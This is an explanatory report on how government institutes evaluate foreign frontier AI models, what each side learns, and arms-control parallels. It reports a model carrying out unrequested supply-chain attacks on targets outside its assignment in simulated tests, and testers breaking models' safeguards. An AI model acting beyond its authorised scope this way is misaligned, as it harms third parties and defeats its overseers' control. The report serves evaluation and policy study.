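# What Foreign Testers and AI Developers Learn About Each Other from Frontier Model Evaluations

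## Who tests foreign AI models, and what passes between tester and host

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI system, usually a large language model, that matches or beats the best systems of its day. Training one takes so much computing power that only a handful of companies do it, most of them American, with several Chinese firms close behind. Since late 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test these models for dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Some of this testing, called pre-release evaluation, happens before the public can use the model. Because the developers are concentrated in the United States and China, institutes in other countries mostly test foreign models.

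The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) defines an evaluation as a thorough assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. It lists four groups of these properties: abilities that would make it easier for someone to cause harm; effects on society, such as manipulation and bias; the strength of the system's safeguards; and tendencies, such as deception, that could lead to a loss of human control. In this report, the tester is the body, usually a government institute, that evaluates a model it did not build. The host is the developer of that model, and the host state is the government with authority over the developer.

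Both the tester and the host learn from an evaluation, and some of what they learn may be valuable for reasons unrelated to safety. Intelligence yield is what one side learns from an evaluation that it could not have learned as soon, or as surely, by other means. The yield usually shrinks over time because companies start selling their models and outside researchers publish their own tests.

How much a government gains from testing a model depends partly on whether others can use it too. UK testers had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), and once the model was on sale, any government could buy access and run its own tests. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but did not release it to the public. The British institute was the only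 government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The Star, 2026), a reprinted New York Times report. Other foreign governments could only read what the institute chose to publish.

The host company likewise learns nothing new from seeing that British testers worry about biological weapons, since the institute publishes its priorities. It might learn something if the prompts showed which scenarios the testers took most seriously.

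### The testing bodies

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is the oldest of these bodies. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its founding mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from advances in AI. A host that thinks about espionage will have noticed that its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and that it works with the national security agencies on emerging threats.

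UK AISI has no power to compel access. Its founding paper describes it as "not a regulator" and gives it no say over releases. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that only legislation could change this, and that the institute depends on companies' goodwill, which failed for 17 days in autumn 2026 after the White House asked developers to hold new models back. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, has called for a regulator that could compel access, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). The responsible minister has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a statutory one.

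The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department that the government renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026. It has voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, so most of its known work is on domestic models. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* openly states that the agreements are meant to give the government a clear understanding of AI capabilities and of "the state of international AI competition". The second aim is closer to intelligence than to product safety. The centre is small, with $10 million a year and no permanent head, and it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

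The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, so it is a regulator, unlike the British and American institutes. Few of the leading developers are European, so most of the frontier models it supervises come from abroad. Singapore's AI Safety Institute is much smaller. The government gave the role to a research centre at Nanyang Technological University in 2024, and the institute has since tested models jointly with its foreign counterparts, including in languages other than English.

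### Four ways to reach a foreign model

Most cross-border testing of unreleased models rests on a voluntary agreement with the developer. UK AISI has such agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, as Paul Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026. The developer largely sets the terms. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, observe that a developer who dislikes what an evaluator asks for can withdraw without penalty. Companies mostly stay because governments know things about weapons, intelligence and attackers that AI companies do not, and because government testers find flaws the companies would like to fix.

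Two governments can also test together. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* describes an agreement between the British and American institutes to do so, and to share model access and research and exchange staff. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI had worked with the British on evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic systems. Joint testing involves the host state directly, so information can pass between the two governments as well as between tester and company. American officials can watch how the foreign tester works, and British officials may see what American specialists look for.

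In the EU, the law can replace a developer's consent to testing. The AI Act empowers the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models and, as Bucknall and colleagues note, to appoint independent experts to do so on its behalf. Developers who sign the accompanying Code of Practice also commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access. Bucknall and colleagues warn that, although the evaluator is the weaker party in voluntary testing, a badly drafted legal requirement could reverse this and leave the model less secure.

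The remaining route is to test an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download without permission. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* mentions CAISI's published evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that releases its models this way. A tester running the weights on its own machines can examine everything inside the model, and the host sees none of the testing. But the tester gets no briefing from the developer and no access before release. Its lead time, the interval before others can obtain the same finding, is close to nil unless it has better tests or more patience than others with the same weights.

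### What "access" consists of

Charnock and colleagues sort access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and reads outputs. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as log-probabilities, which show how much probability the model assigns to each possible next fragment of text. White-box access gives the tester the weights, the activations inside the network, and the ability to retrain it.

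Log-probabilities illustrate why the levels are contentious. A tester who has them can work out a model's average performance on a question without asking it repeatedly, which saves money and reduces statistical noise. The tester can also use them to work out the model's hidden dimension, a basic measure of its size that companies keep secret.

Charnock and colleagues then combine model access with information about the model and time to test it, giving three levels. Access Level 1 pairs black-box access with minimal information and might be enough for a minor update. Level 2 pairs grey-box access with substantial information, for a release that brings a significant jump in ability. Level 3 gives the tester white-box access and comprehensive information, and they would reserve it for step changes or for cases where the decision to release depends on the result. They believe the three levels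 match the three readings of "appropriate" in the EU Code ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes), though the Code does not spell out what each reading means in practice.

Real arrangements do not fit neatly on this ladder. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave UK AISI: prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, the option to switch off some protections, and helpful-only models, which lack some of the guardrails that make a model refuse harmful requests. OpenAI also shared the reasoning traces of its safety monitors, the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer, which companies often hide from users or show only in summary. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) has a similar list, with safeguard architecture,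 known vulnerabilities and live scores from the classifiers that screen conversations. Neither list includes weights, training data or an account of how the company trained its models. Both describe something close to black-box access to the main model, along with a great deal of information about its defences.

The helpful-only version affects how much a tester can learn that others can't, because the public never gets it. Release closes most of the gap between a tester and everyone else, but an outsider who wants to know the upper limit of a model's ability must first get past its safeguards. British testers told the New York Times that they broke through those on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, which suggests that a helpful-only model saves a skilled team time and adds certainty more than it reveals abilities the team could not otherwise reach. Less skilled outsiders would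 have more trouble getting past the safeguards.

Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which is called elicitation. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* covers rewording prompts, adjusting settings, further training, breaking safeguards, and scaffolding (wrapping the model in software that gives it tools or lets it retry). The institute concedes that it is a long way from being able to claim that it draws out as much as a determined attacker might. Reasoning traces help because they can show whether a model failed a task or declined to try.

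### One evaluation, from agreement to report

The institute's *Early lessons* also describes how one of its evaluations runs. It predates the institute's change of name, so details may be out of date.

Once the agreement is in place, and before anyone touches the model, the team writes down its experiments, baselines, scoring rules and the kind of headline claims it expects to make, and reviewers approve them. The team does this in advance because time is short, as a company may be days from release. Each company and each exercise gets a code name, and only people on a named list know about the work, because even a model's existence can be a commercial secret.

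The host then gives the team credentials for an interface on the host's servers. The institute asks for two versions of the model, the one planned for release and a helpful-only one, along with the ability to turn safeguards on and off and to fine-tune the model. It also asks to talk regularly with the company's evaluators about the model's abilities, the elicitation techniques that work on it and the company's internal results.

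The institute tests models in tiers. The lightest tier uses automated question sets and agent tasks. A typical agent task asks the model to break into a practice computer and find a hidden "flag". The institute estimates that this tier takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Surprising results lead to one to two weeks of more manual work, then perhaps several weeks with outside experts and human volunteers. The institute's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 was short even for the lightest tier.

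The host receives the testers' prompts and can keep a query log, a record of every prompt and answer, from which it could in principle reconstruct much of the test. UK AISI wants guarantees that hosts will not log. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators ever get the no-retention terms that some companies offer other customers, or whether anyone could verify that a host was following them. Some test designers act on the assumption that hosts will keep their questions. The makers of ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set. Hosts may want to see the prompts to check that testers are staying within agreed bounds, or to help them. After one early audit, Anthropic staff said they could have helped the auditors do better if they had known more about the method.

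Finally, the tester reports to the host, ideally before release, and the host makes changes. From May to August 2025, UK AISI and OpenAI repeated this cycle in roughly weekly meetings. UK AISI sent more than a dozen vulnerability reports and attacked the system again after repairs. At the time of *Early lessons*, the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that touch on national security.

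| What crosses | Direction | What the receiving side could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Host to tester | That the model exists and when it may ship; with a helpful-only version, its upper limits |
| Access credentials | Host to tester | Little beyond which controls the host is willing to expose |
| Briefings and safeguard documents | Host to tester | How the host defends the model, and its own test scores |
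| Outputs, sometimes with reasoning traces or log-probabilities | Host to tester | What the model can do, and possibly hints of its design |
| Prompts | Tester to host | Which scenarios the tester cares about, and at what level of detail |
| Test code and scoring rubrics | Mostly stay with the tester; fragments reach the host inside prompts | How the tester measures danger |
| Results | Tester to host, with some going to allied governments and the public | Which weaknesses to fix, and what alarms the tester |

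A foreign tester could gain two kinds of knowledge. Capability knowledge is what a model can do and how soon others will be able to do the same. Method knowledge is how the developer built it, which is what a rival would pay for. Public accounts of method knowledge conflict slightly. UK AISI advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, while the New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train the top models. Both may be true if "development approaches" mainly means safeguards, as the OpenAI and Anthropic lists suggest. It is still unclear whether a tester could work out from outputs and reasoning traces what the briefings leave out, and whether its capability knowledge arrives early enough to be useful once the model is on sale. A foreign tester may gain little useful knowledge of either kind. The host plainly gains free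 security work from people with rare expertise. It may also learn what a foreign government fears, and that knowledge may reach the host state.

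## Theories of when inspection reveals too much

Governments faced this problem in arms control long before anyone tested AI models. A state that lets foreign inspectors into its bases to prove it has no forbidden weapons also lets them see whatever else is there. Political scientists have worked out when this makes an agreement impossible, and much, but not all, of their reasoning applies to model testing.

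### The transparency–security trade-off

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that rival states seldom agree to limit arms because the inspections needed to prove compliance would reveal too much. In principle, rivals could negotiate the same outcome they reach by arming and save the money, which came to about $2.7 trillion worldwide in 2016. The usual explanation for why they seldom do is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state could prove its honesty by letting the other side inspect it.

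In their model, one state may secretly arm and a rival tries to catch it. The first state can stay closed, so that the rival has only its spies and satellites, or open itself to inspectors. Each round of arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If a round fails, the rival detects the attempt with probability τ, which is higher when inspectors are present. The state will keep to a deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

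Here S is the total benefit of having a deal, W is what the state could expect from a conflict once it had the new weapons, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, which is the benefit of the deal multiplied by the chance of being caught. The right side is a cheat's expected gain, minus the cost. Better monitoring raises the left side, so there is a minimum τ, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement, below which no deal holds.

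If spies and satellites can reach that minimum, the two states don't need inspectors. Otherwise the arming state has to open up, and there is also a maximum, because inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. Beyond some level of openness, the rival would do better to use what it has learned than to keep to the deal. The security requirement is that openness not exceed this maximum, so a deal with inspections is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

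In this model, if inspections revealed nothing except compliance, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring. Whether a deal is possible therefore depends on which other secrets are "colocated" with the thing under inspection. Uranium enrichment plants are large, few and often separate from other military work. Turning the uranium into a bomb takes little space, looks like ordinary explosives testing and could happen at any of a country's bases, so checking for it would expose far more.

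Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. In the 1990s the United States wanted inspectors to search Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work. But he also lived in them, Washington was backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had already penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took Saddam's obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, when he had none. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count, but did not limit aircraft or armies. Britain opposed inspections of its land and air forces partly because they would reveal its weakness, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

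The third case is the superpowers' Cold War rivalry, where the most useful episode is the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised that it could not accept them itself. Later in the decade, negotiators settled on far narrower access, including a sensor outside a missile factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type but nothing about the design of the others. The Soviet leadership had meanwhile decided that inspections would embarrass its military more than weaken it, and both sides signed the treaty.

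These cases are better evidence that the mechanism exists than that it is important. The three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, but the size of the cases is little evidence of how much of that spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also claim that the 2003 Iraq war would not have happened without the trade-off, which assumes that Washington would have believed a clean inspection report. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* raises the more basic objection that both sides have to want a deal before the technicalities of verification matter. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), also puts more weight on politics. According to New Books Network, she argues that uncertainty from domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible.

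### Open Skies: limiting what the inspector can see

The Treaty on Open Skies, which 24 countries signed in March 1992, dealt with the trade-off by limiting the inspectors' equipment. Members may fly unarmed aircraft over one another's entire territory, including military bases. The host can ask for a different route because of weather or safety but can't close off an area.

*Treaty On Open Skies* (2002), the text published by the Government of Canada, deliberately limits the quality of the sensors. Resolution may be no finer than 30 centimetres for cameras, 50 centimetres for infrared scanners and 3 metres for radar. Every sensor must be commercially available to all members. Covers that can only be removed from outside the aircraft block the sensors on the way to and from the observation route, and the crew may not record electronic signals. *When better resolution is not good the treaty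 on open skies*, a paper from the US Air Force, describes the unusual task of building sensors to a fixed resolution because a sharper picture would breach the treaty.

The Congressional Research Service (2019), which advises the US Congress, judged that this equipment could show military forces, factories and railways but not sensitive details such as electronics. Hosts also get a copy of the data and 72 hours' notice, enough to pause a secret exercise. Members had flown about 1,500 missions by October 2019. How much a government learned from the photographs depended on what other sources it had. The flights offered little new to the United States and Russia, which have spy satellites, but they were the only timely source of overhead pictures for most members, which had no satellites.

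A limit on sensors works only while everyone agrees on what the sensors can do. When Russia replaced film with digital cameras for its Open Skies flights, the United States at first refused to approve them in 2018 but did so later that year. Some American officials feared that better optics would help Russia make up for weak satellites. Others replied that the new cameras were within the treaty's limits and less sharp than commercial satellites. Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and Moscow, and the United States limited flights over Hawaii in return. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, lists Open Skies and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles among the abandoned treaties. Both had well-designed limits on inspection but were abandoned for political reasons.

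Black-box access to an AI model restricts what a tester can learn, as a limited sensor restricts an inspector, but less reliably. Another flight with the same camera won't show what is inside a radar, but a tester who asks a model thousands of carefully chosen questions learns more with each one, and with log-probabilities can work out the model's hidden dimension. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that legal agreements could control this risk, or perhaps software that detects the systematic queries needed for such an extraction.

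A host could impose a much stricter limit, closer to the sensor at the missile factory, by running an agreed test itself and reporting only the score. The tester would learn almost nothing about the model's design. It also could not rephrase a question, try better tools, or check whether the model had failed or refused, so the score would be weaker evidence of how dangerous the model is.

### How far the theory applies to AI models

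Arms control scholars are pessimistic about agreements on AI. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) compared 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and that access reveals more when the technology is widely used. Technologies with both problems, such as cyber weapons, fall into what they call a "dead zone", where almost no agreements have emerged. They expect AI to fall there too. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that agreements against building superintelligence are an exception, because such a project would need enormous, conspicuous data centres that a state could keep separate from its military computing. That argument would weaken if developers learned to spread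 training across many smaller sites.

These forecasts concern agreements that limit AI, but most model testing doesn't enforce a limit. Such testing isn't meant to catch the host cheating, so it has no fixed minimum of transparency, and a tester who gets less access can still publish a weaker conclusion. This helps to explain why testing goes ahead on terms that an arms inspector would reject. Charnock and colleagues find that outside evaluators still get inconsistent access and often can't verify what hosts tell them.

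The danger to the inspected side also changes. Britain will not attack an American data centre over a weakness its testers found in a model. But the commitment problem behind Coe and Vaynman's theory remains, since a tester can't prove that its government will use the findings only for safety, and UK AISI works openly with the British security agencies. The original theory fits the United States and China much better. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that negotiators have historically worried less about trade secrets than about security. Trade secrets matter more in model testing than they did in arms control because the inspected party is a company, and they are most of what it has to lose.

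Colocation causes a problem in AI evaluations that missile negotiators didn't have, because they could separate the banned missile from the secrets around it. If a foreign institute tests whether a model can break into a power company's network, the safety finding is also the militarily interesting fact. A host can't have that capability tested without revealing it to the tester, but it can still protect method knowledge, because a tester can measure hacking skill without learning how the company trained the model.

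Once a company releases a model, testers can examine it without the company's help, much as satellites let arms inspectors look without the host's. The trade-off is therefore sharpest before release, or when the company never releases the model. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that when a technology falls in the dead zone, governments should watch what it does rather than inspect how it works. Black-box testing already comes close to this, with the advantage that testers see harmful behaviour before anyone gets hurt.

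### Mutual privacy

In Coe and Vaynman's theory, inspectors have few secrets to protect. The theory still holds when both states can arm and inspect each other, but in it no one learns anything from the inspectors' questions. AI testers reveal information through their questions, and Bucknall and colleagues use sets to define the resulting problem.

The model's owner, M, and the evaluator, E, each know some information, I_M and I_E, and these sets may overlap. Each also has a private set, P_M or P_E, that it wants to keep from the other. R_E is what the evaluator needs from the owner to run the test, and R_M is what the owner needs from the evaluator. There is a privacy problem if P_M ∩ R_E is not empty, meaning that the evaluator needs something the owner wants to hide. The paper mistakenly describes P_M ∩ R_E as the owner wanting to know something that the evaluator would keep private,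 which by its own definitions is P_E ∩ R_M. The problem is mutual when neither intersection is empty.

"Information" here includes facts, knowledge of what the other side is doing, access to objects such as weights and datasets, and assurances, for example that a secret has stayed secret.

| Information | Holder | Why the holder hides it | What the other side needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and other internals | Host | They cost tens of millions of dollars to produce, and a thief could reuse them | Stronger tests, and a look at how the model works |
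| Architecture and training methods | Host | Rivals could copy them | Explanations for odd behaviour, and ideas for fixing it |
| Training data | Host | Cost, privacy law and possible copyright claims | A check on whether the model had already seen the answers |
| Version without safeguards | Host | Misuse and embarrassment | The upper limit of what the model can do |
| Test questions and scoring | Tester | The host could train on them, and some contain dangerous information | Proof that the tester is staying within agreed limits |

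Whether evaluators should see training data is among the hardest questions to settle. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in a programming language for diagrams, which is less impressive if its training data held many such drawings. An evaluator can't tell whether it did without inspecting the data. In support of the testers, Bucknall and colleagues recall that Volkswagen wrote software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced emissions only during them. An AI developer could manipulate a test more easily, since it usually knows when one is happening and controls the system throughout.

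In the last row of the table, unlike the others, the host needs only an assurance about the tester's conduct, and reading the test questions is the easiest way to get it. If something else could give the same assurance, the overlap would disappear. One candidate is secure enclaves, hardware that keeps data encrypted while computing on it. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a first pilot of them. Another is a neutral intermediary who sees everything and tells each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but the host would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Coe and Vaynman raise the same worry about third-party arms inspectors, and the CIA's use of the inspections in Iraq supports it.

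Some of the owner's secrets are also easier to protect than they look. A tester needs to know that the version it tested is the one the public gets, and an arbitrary serial number could show that without describing the model. The formalism records whether an overlap exists, but not how damaging the overlap is or how much worse the test would be without it.

### Why rivals find evaluations harder to share

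*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), by a different group with the same lead author, names four risks of such cooperation. Joint work could advance dangerous AI abilities everywhere or help one rival catch up with the other. It could also expose secrets about other sensitive matters, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid, or let someone do harm directly, for instance by planting a backdoor in shared software.

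Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues apply these risks to four areas and judge research on verification methods and on shared protocols to be easier than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols mostly record what all parties already know. Verification checks an existing claim, such as how much computing power a company used, so it need not uncover anything new. The researchers compare verification to the fixed resolution of Open Skies cameras. An evaluation, by contrast, is meant to reveal something that nobody knew, or that only the host knew.

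Elicitation is the clearest case, because a rival can use the testers' techniques to improve its own models. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tests, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also lets anyone trying to build that ability measure their progress. Tests of cyberattack or weapons skills can contain sensitive knowledge, and joint testing may require each side to give the other privileged access to its models and systems.

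The ranking is a judgement by a large group of researchers, who had no data on how often joint work has leaked anything. It covers research on verification, which is less intrusive than verification itself. They acknowledge that inspectors in a data centre could learn about its hardware and security systems. They also don't rule out joint evaluations. Tests for bias or false statements carry little of this risk, and so does shared testing software without the sensitive questions. The second risk is mild for UK AISI, which is testing an ally's models, but it would be the main objection to a Chinese institute doing the same work.

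### What a test result is worth

None of these theories measures how much a tester gains. The simple calculation below uses invented numbers to show what that gain depends on.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that a new foreign model can carry out a certain cyberattack. Its institute has a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one passes 5% of the time, perhaps through luck or a flaw in the test. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is capable once it has passed:

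(0.30 × 0.90) ÷ (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05) = 0.27 ÷ 0.305 ≈ 89%

If the model fails, the same rule gives about 4%. Either result moves the government's estimate far from 30%, but information is valuable only if it changes what someone does. Suppose the attack would do £100 million of damage and £50 million of defences would prevent all of it. Without the test, the government does nothing, because its expected loss of £30 million is less than the cost of the defences. With the test, it buys the defences if the model passes and does nothing if the model fails. Its expected total cost, including defences, falls from £30 million to £18.25 million, so the test is worth £11.75 million.

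Changing one assumption at a time has large effects:

| Change | Chance the model is capable, after a pass / after a failure | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% / 4% | £11.75 million |
| Weaker elicitation: a capable model passes only half the time | 81% / 18% | £5.75 million |
| The government was already 95% sure the model was capable | Over 99% / 67% | Nothing |
| Defences cost £3 million | 89% / 4% | Nothing |
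| Defences cost £95 million | 89% / 4% | Nothing |

In the last three rows, the government does the same thing whatever the test result. A model that passes is probably dangerous even if elicitation was weak, but weak elicitation makes a failure much less reassuring. This is one reason testers press for helpful-only models and more time.

The calculation so far assumes that the government has no other way to learn the result. Now suppose that the damage builds up evenly over the ten weeks after release, that defences work as soon as the government buys them, and that outsiders run an equally good test once the model is on sale. If they publish on release day, the private test is worth nothing. If they publish a week later, it is worth £2.7 million, which is one week's damage (£10 million) multiplied by the 27% chance that the model is capable and passes. Each further week of delay adds the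 same amount until the delay reaches a little over four weeks. After that, the public result would come too late for the defences to be worth buying, and the value of the private test stays at the original £11.75 million.

Defences take time to install, so some of the lead time has to come before release. But if the work takes a week, a month's notice is no more useful than a week's. When a company keeps a model from the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos, the tester gets a much longer lead, although the threat is also smaller while few people have the model.

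To judge what a foreign tester gains from early access, a host state should ask which decisions the tester's government would make differently, and how many weeks sooner. UK AISI can't block a release, so the decisions open to Britain are mostly about its own defences, what it tells its allies, and what it asks the host to fix. Knowledge of training methods could give a foreign tester a longer advantage, because selling a model doesn't reveal how the company trained it. That advantage could last for years, unless others inferred the methods from the model's outputs.

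## Published results of cross-border evaluations

Foreign testers have published enough results to show how early they learn things and how few others have the same information. The public record is lopsided because testers choose what to publish, some findings go only to developers or security agencies, and most of the detailed public results concern cyberattacks.

### The joint tests of 2024

In November 2024 the British and American institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release test, which examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later they published results for OpenAI's o1. Both tests covered biology, hacking and software development. The American institute gave o1 40 public hacking exercises, and it solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best other model tested. The testers also tried to bypass Claude's safeguards and routinely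 succeeded, as researchers already had with other companies' models.

By the time the reports came out, the upgraded Claude had been on sale for about four weeks and o1 for about two, so an outside team could already have run the public exercises on either model. The governments' only advantage was their time with each model before launch. Both reports gave scores for each subject alongside those of a few reference models, and neither described how the company had trained its model. Later reports have followed the same pattern.

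### Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

By 2026 UK AISI was also using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out a whole attack instead of one isolated task. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and no active defenders. A full takeover requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. According to The Decoder, the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also succeeded 73% of the time on separate expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

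An ordinary customer could not have produced the British test's results, because Anthropic didn't sell the model. But Anthropic had already said roughly the same thing publicly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic considered the model so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Sceptics replied that the company was exaggerating. The British test gave governments a measurement from someone other than the developer, which is useful when the developer has reasons to make its product sound powerful.

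OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which UK AISI dates to the same month, also finished "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models.

UK AISI then tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. The checkpoint finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. UK AISI concluded that a model's abilities can jump without a new release. A tester with continuing access can therefore see changes that a one-off test would miss, while outsiders can't see them until the company releases the new version.

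### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model's hacking ability was public knowledge from the start. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench and previously unknown flaws the model found in browsers and operating systems. OpenAI had also rated the model "Critical", the top level on its own cyber risk scale.

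Private evaluators measured the same jump, so a government could learn how well Astra hacks without having its own institute. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the model with OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol on a test that uses real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on easy challenges and from 17% to 39% on hard ones, but neither model solved any challenges in the top category.

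UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block hacking requests, switched off. Its distinctive finding was that in 29.2% of simulated runs the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people install. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3% of runs.

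OpenAI's own test had given the opposite result. After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it strays beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Both results can be true, since a model that behaves well in one scenario may not in another. But anyone relying on OpenAI's figures would have thought Astra safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in this respect, while the British test suggests the opposite, which is an example of what a host gains from a foreign tester.

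The public learned of the British figures on 28 September, 25 days after the release began. Gooding had already reported that independent tests had found the model exceeding its scope, so the delay mainly kept the public from knowing how large the problem was. Customers could have looked for the same behaviour in the released model, but its classifiers would have made it harder to see how far an attack would go.

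### Zero Energy

UK AISI published Zero Energy, its hardest test so far, on 1 December 2026. Unlike earlier ranges, it has no planted weakness for the model to find. It imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the security design. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* says, citing a newsletter, that the reviewers found no complete route to the target.

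Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test network with three separate Windows domains, for corporate work, management and research. Its defences include single sign-on, a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines. The model starts on a computer loaded with hacking tools, with access to the network but no login. It has to recover the stored password hash of the research domain's main administrator account, which would give it control of the Windows systems there. The institute told the models this goal but gave them no hints.

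GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although The Decoder reports that it nearly completes "The Last Ones". UK AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve Zero Energy.

Press accounts gave two different times for GPT-6.2 Astra to complete a UK AISI cybersecurity test. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported just over five hours, and Help Net Security reported 15.4 hours. Both figures come from UK AISI and are correct. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* explains that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. The median better reflects what the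 model usually does. GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, had a median of 42.6 hours and $429, so the median cost of a successful attack fell by more than half between the two models.

An error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal servers without first breaking into the outer ones. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as saying that this amounted to starting from "a position of assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but not that they could have got in from outside.

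The network also had no security staff watching it, and a Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it worked badly in the simulation. Unlike most companies' systems, the network had no cloud services or real users. But UK AISI calls the results a lower bound, and says that better tools, a larger budget or human guidance could improve them.

The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI launched the model within days, and the results became public on 1 December. The British government therefore knew the outcome a few days before the launch and about two and a half weeks before the public, although OpenAI revealed part of it at launch by rating the model "Critical".

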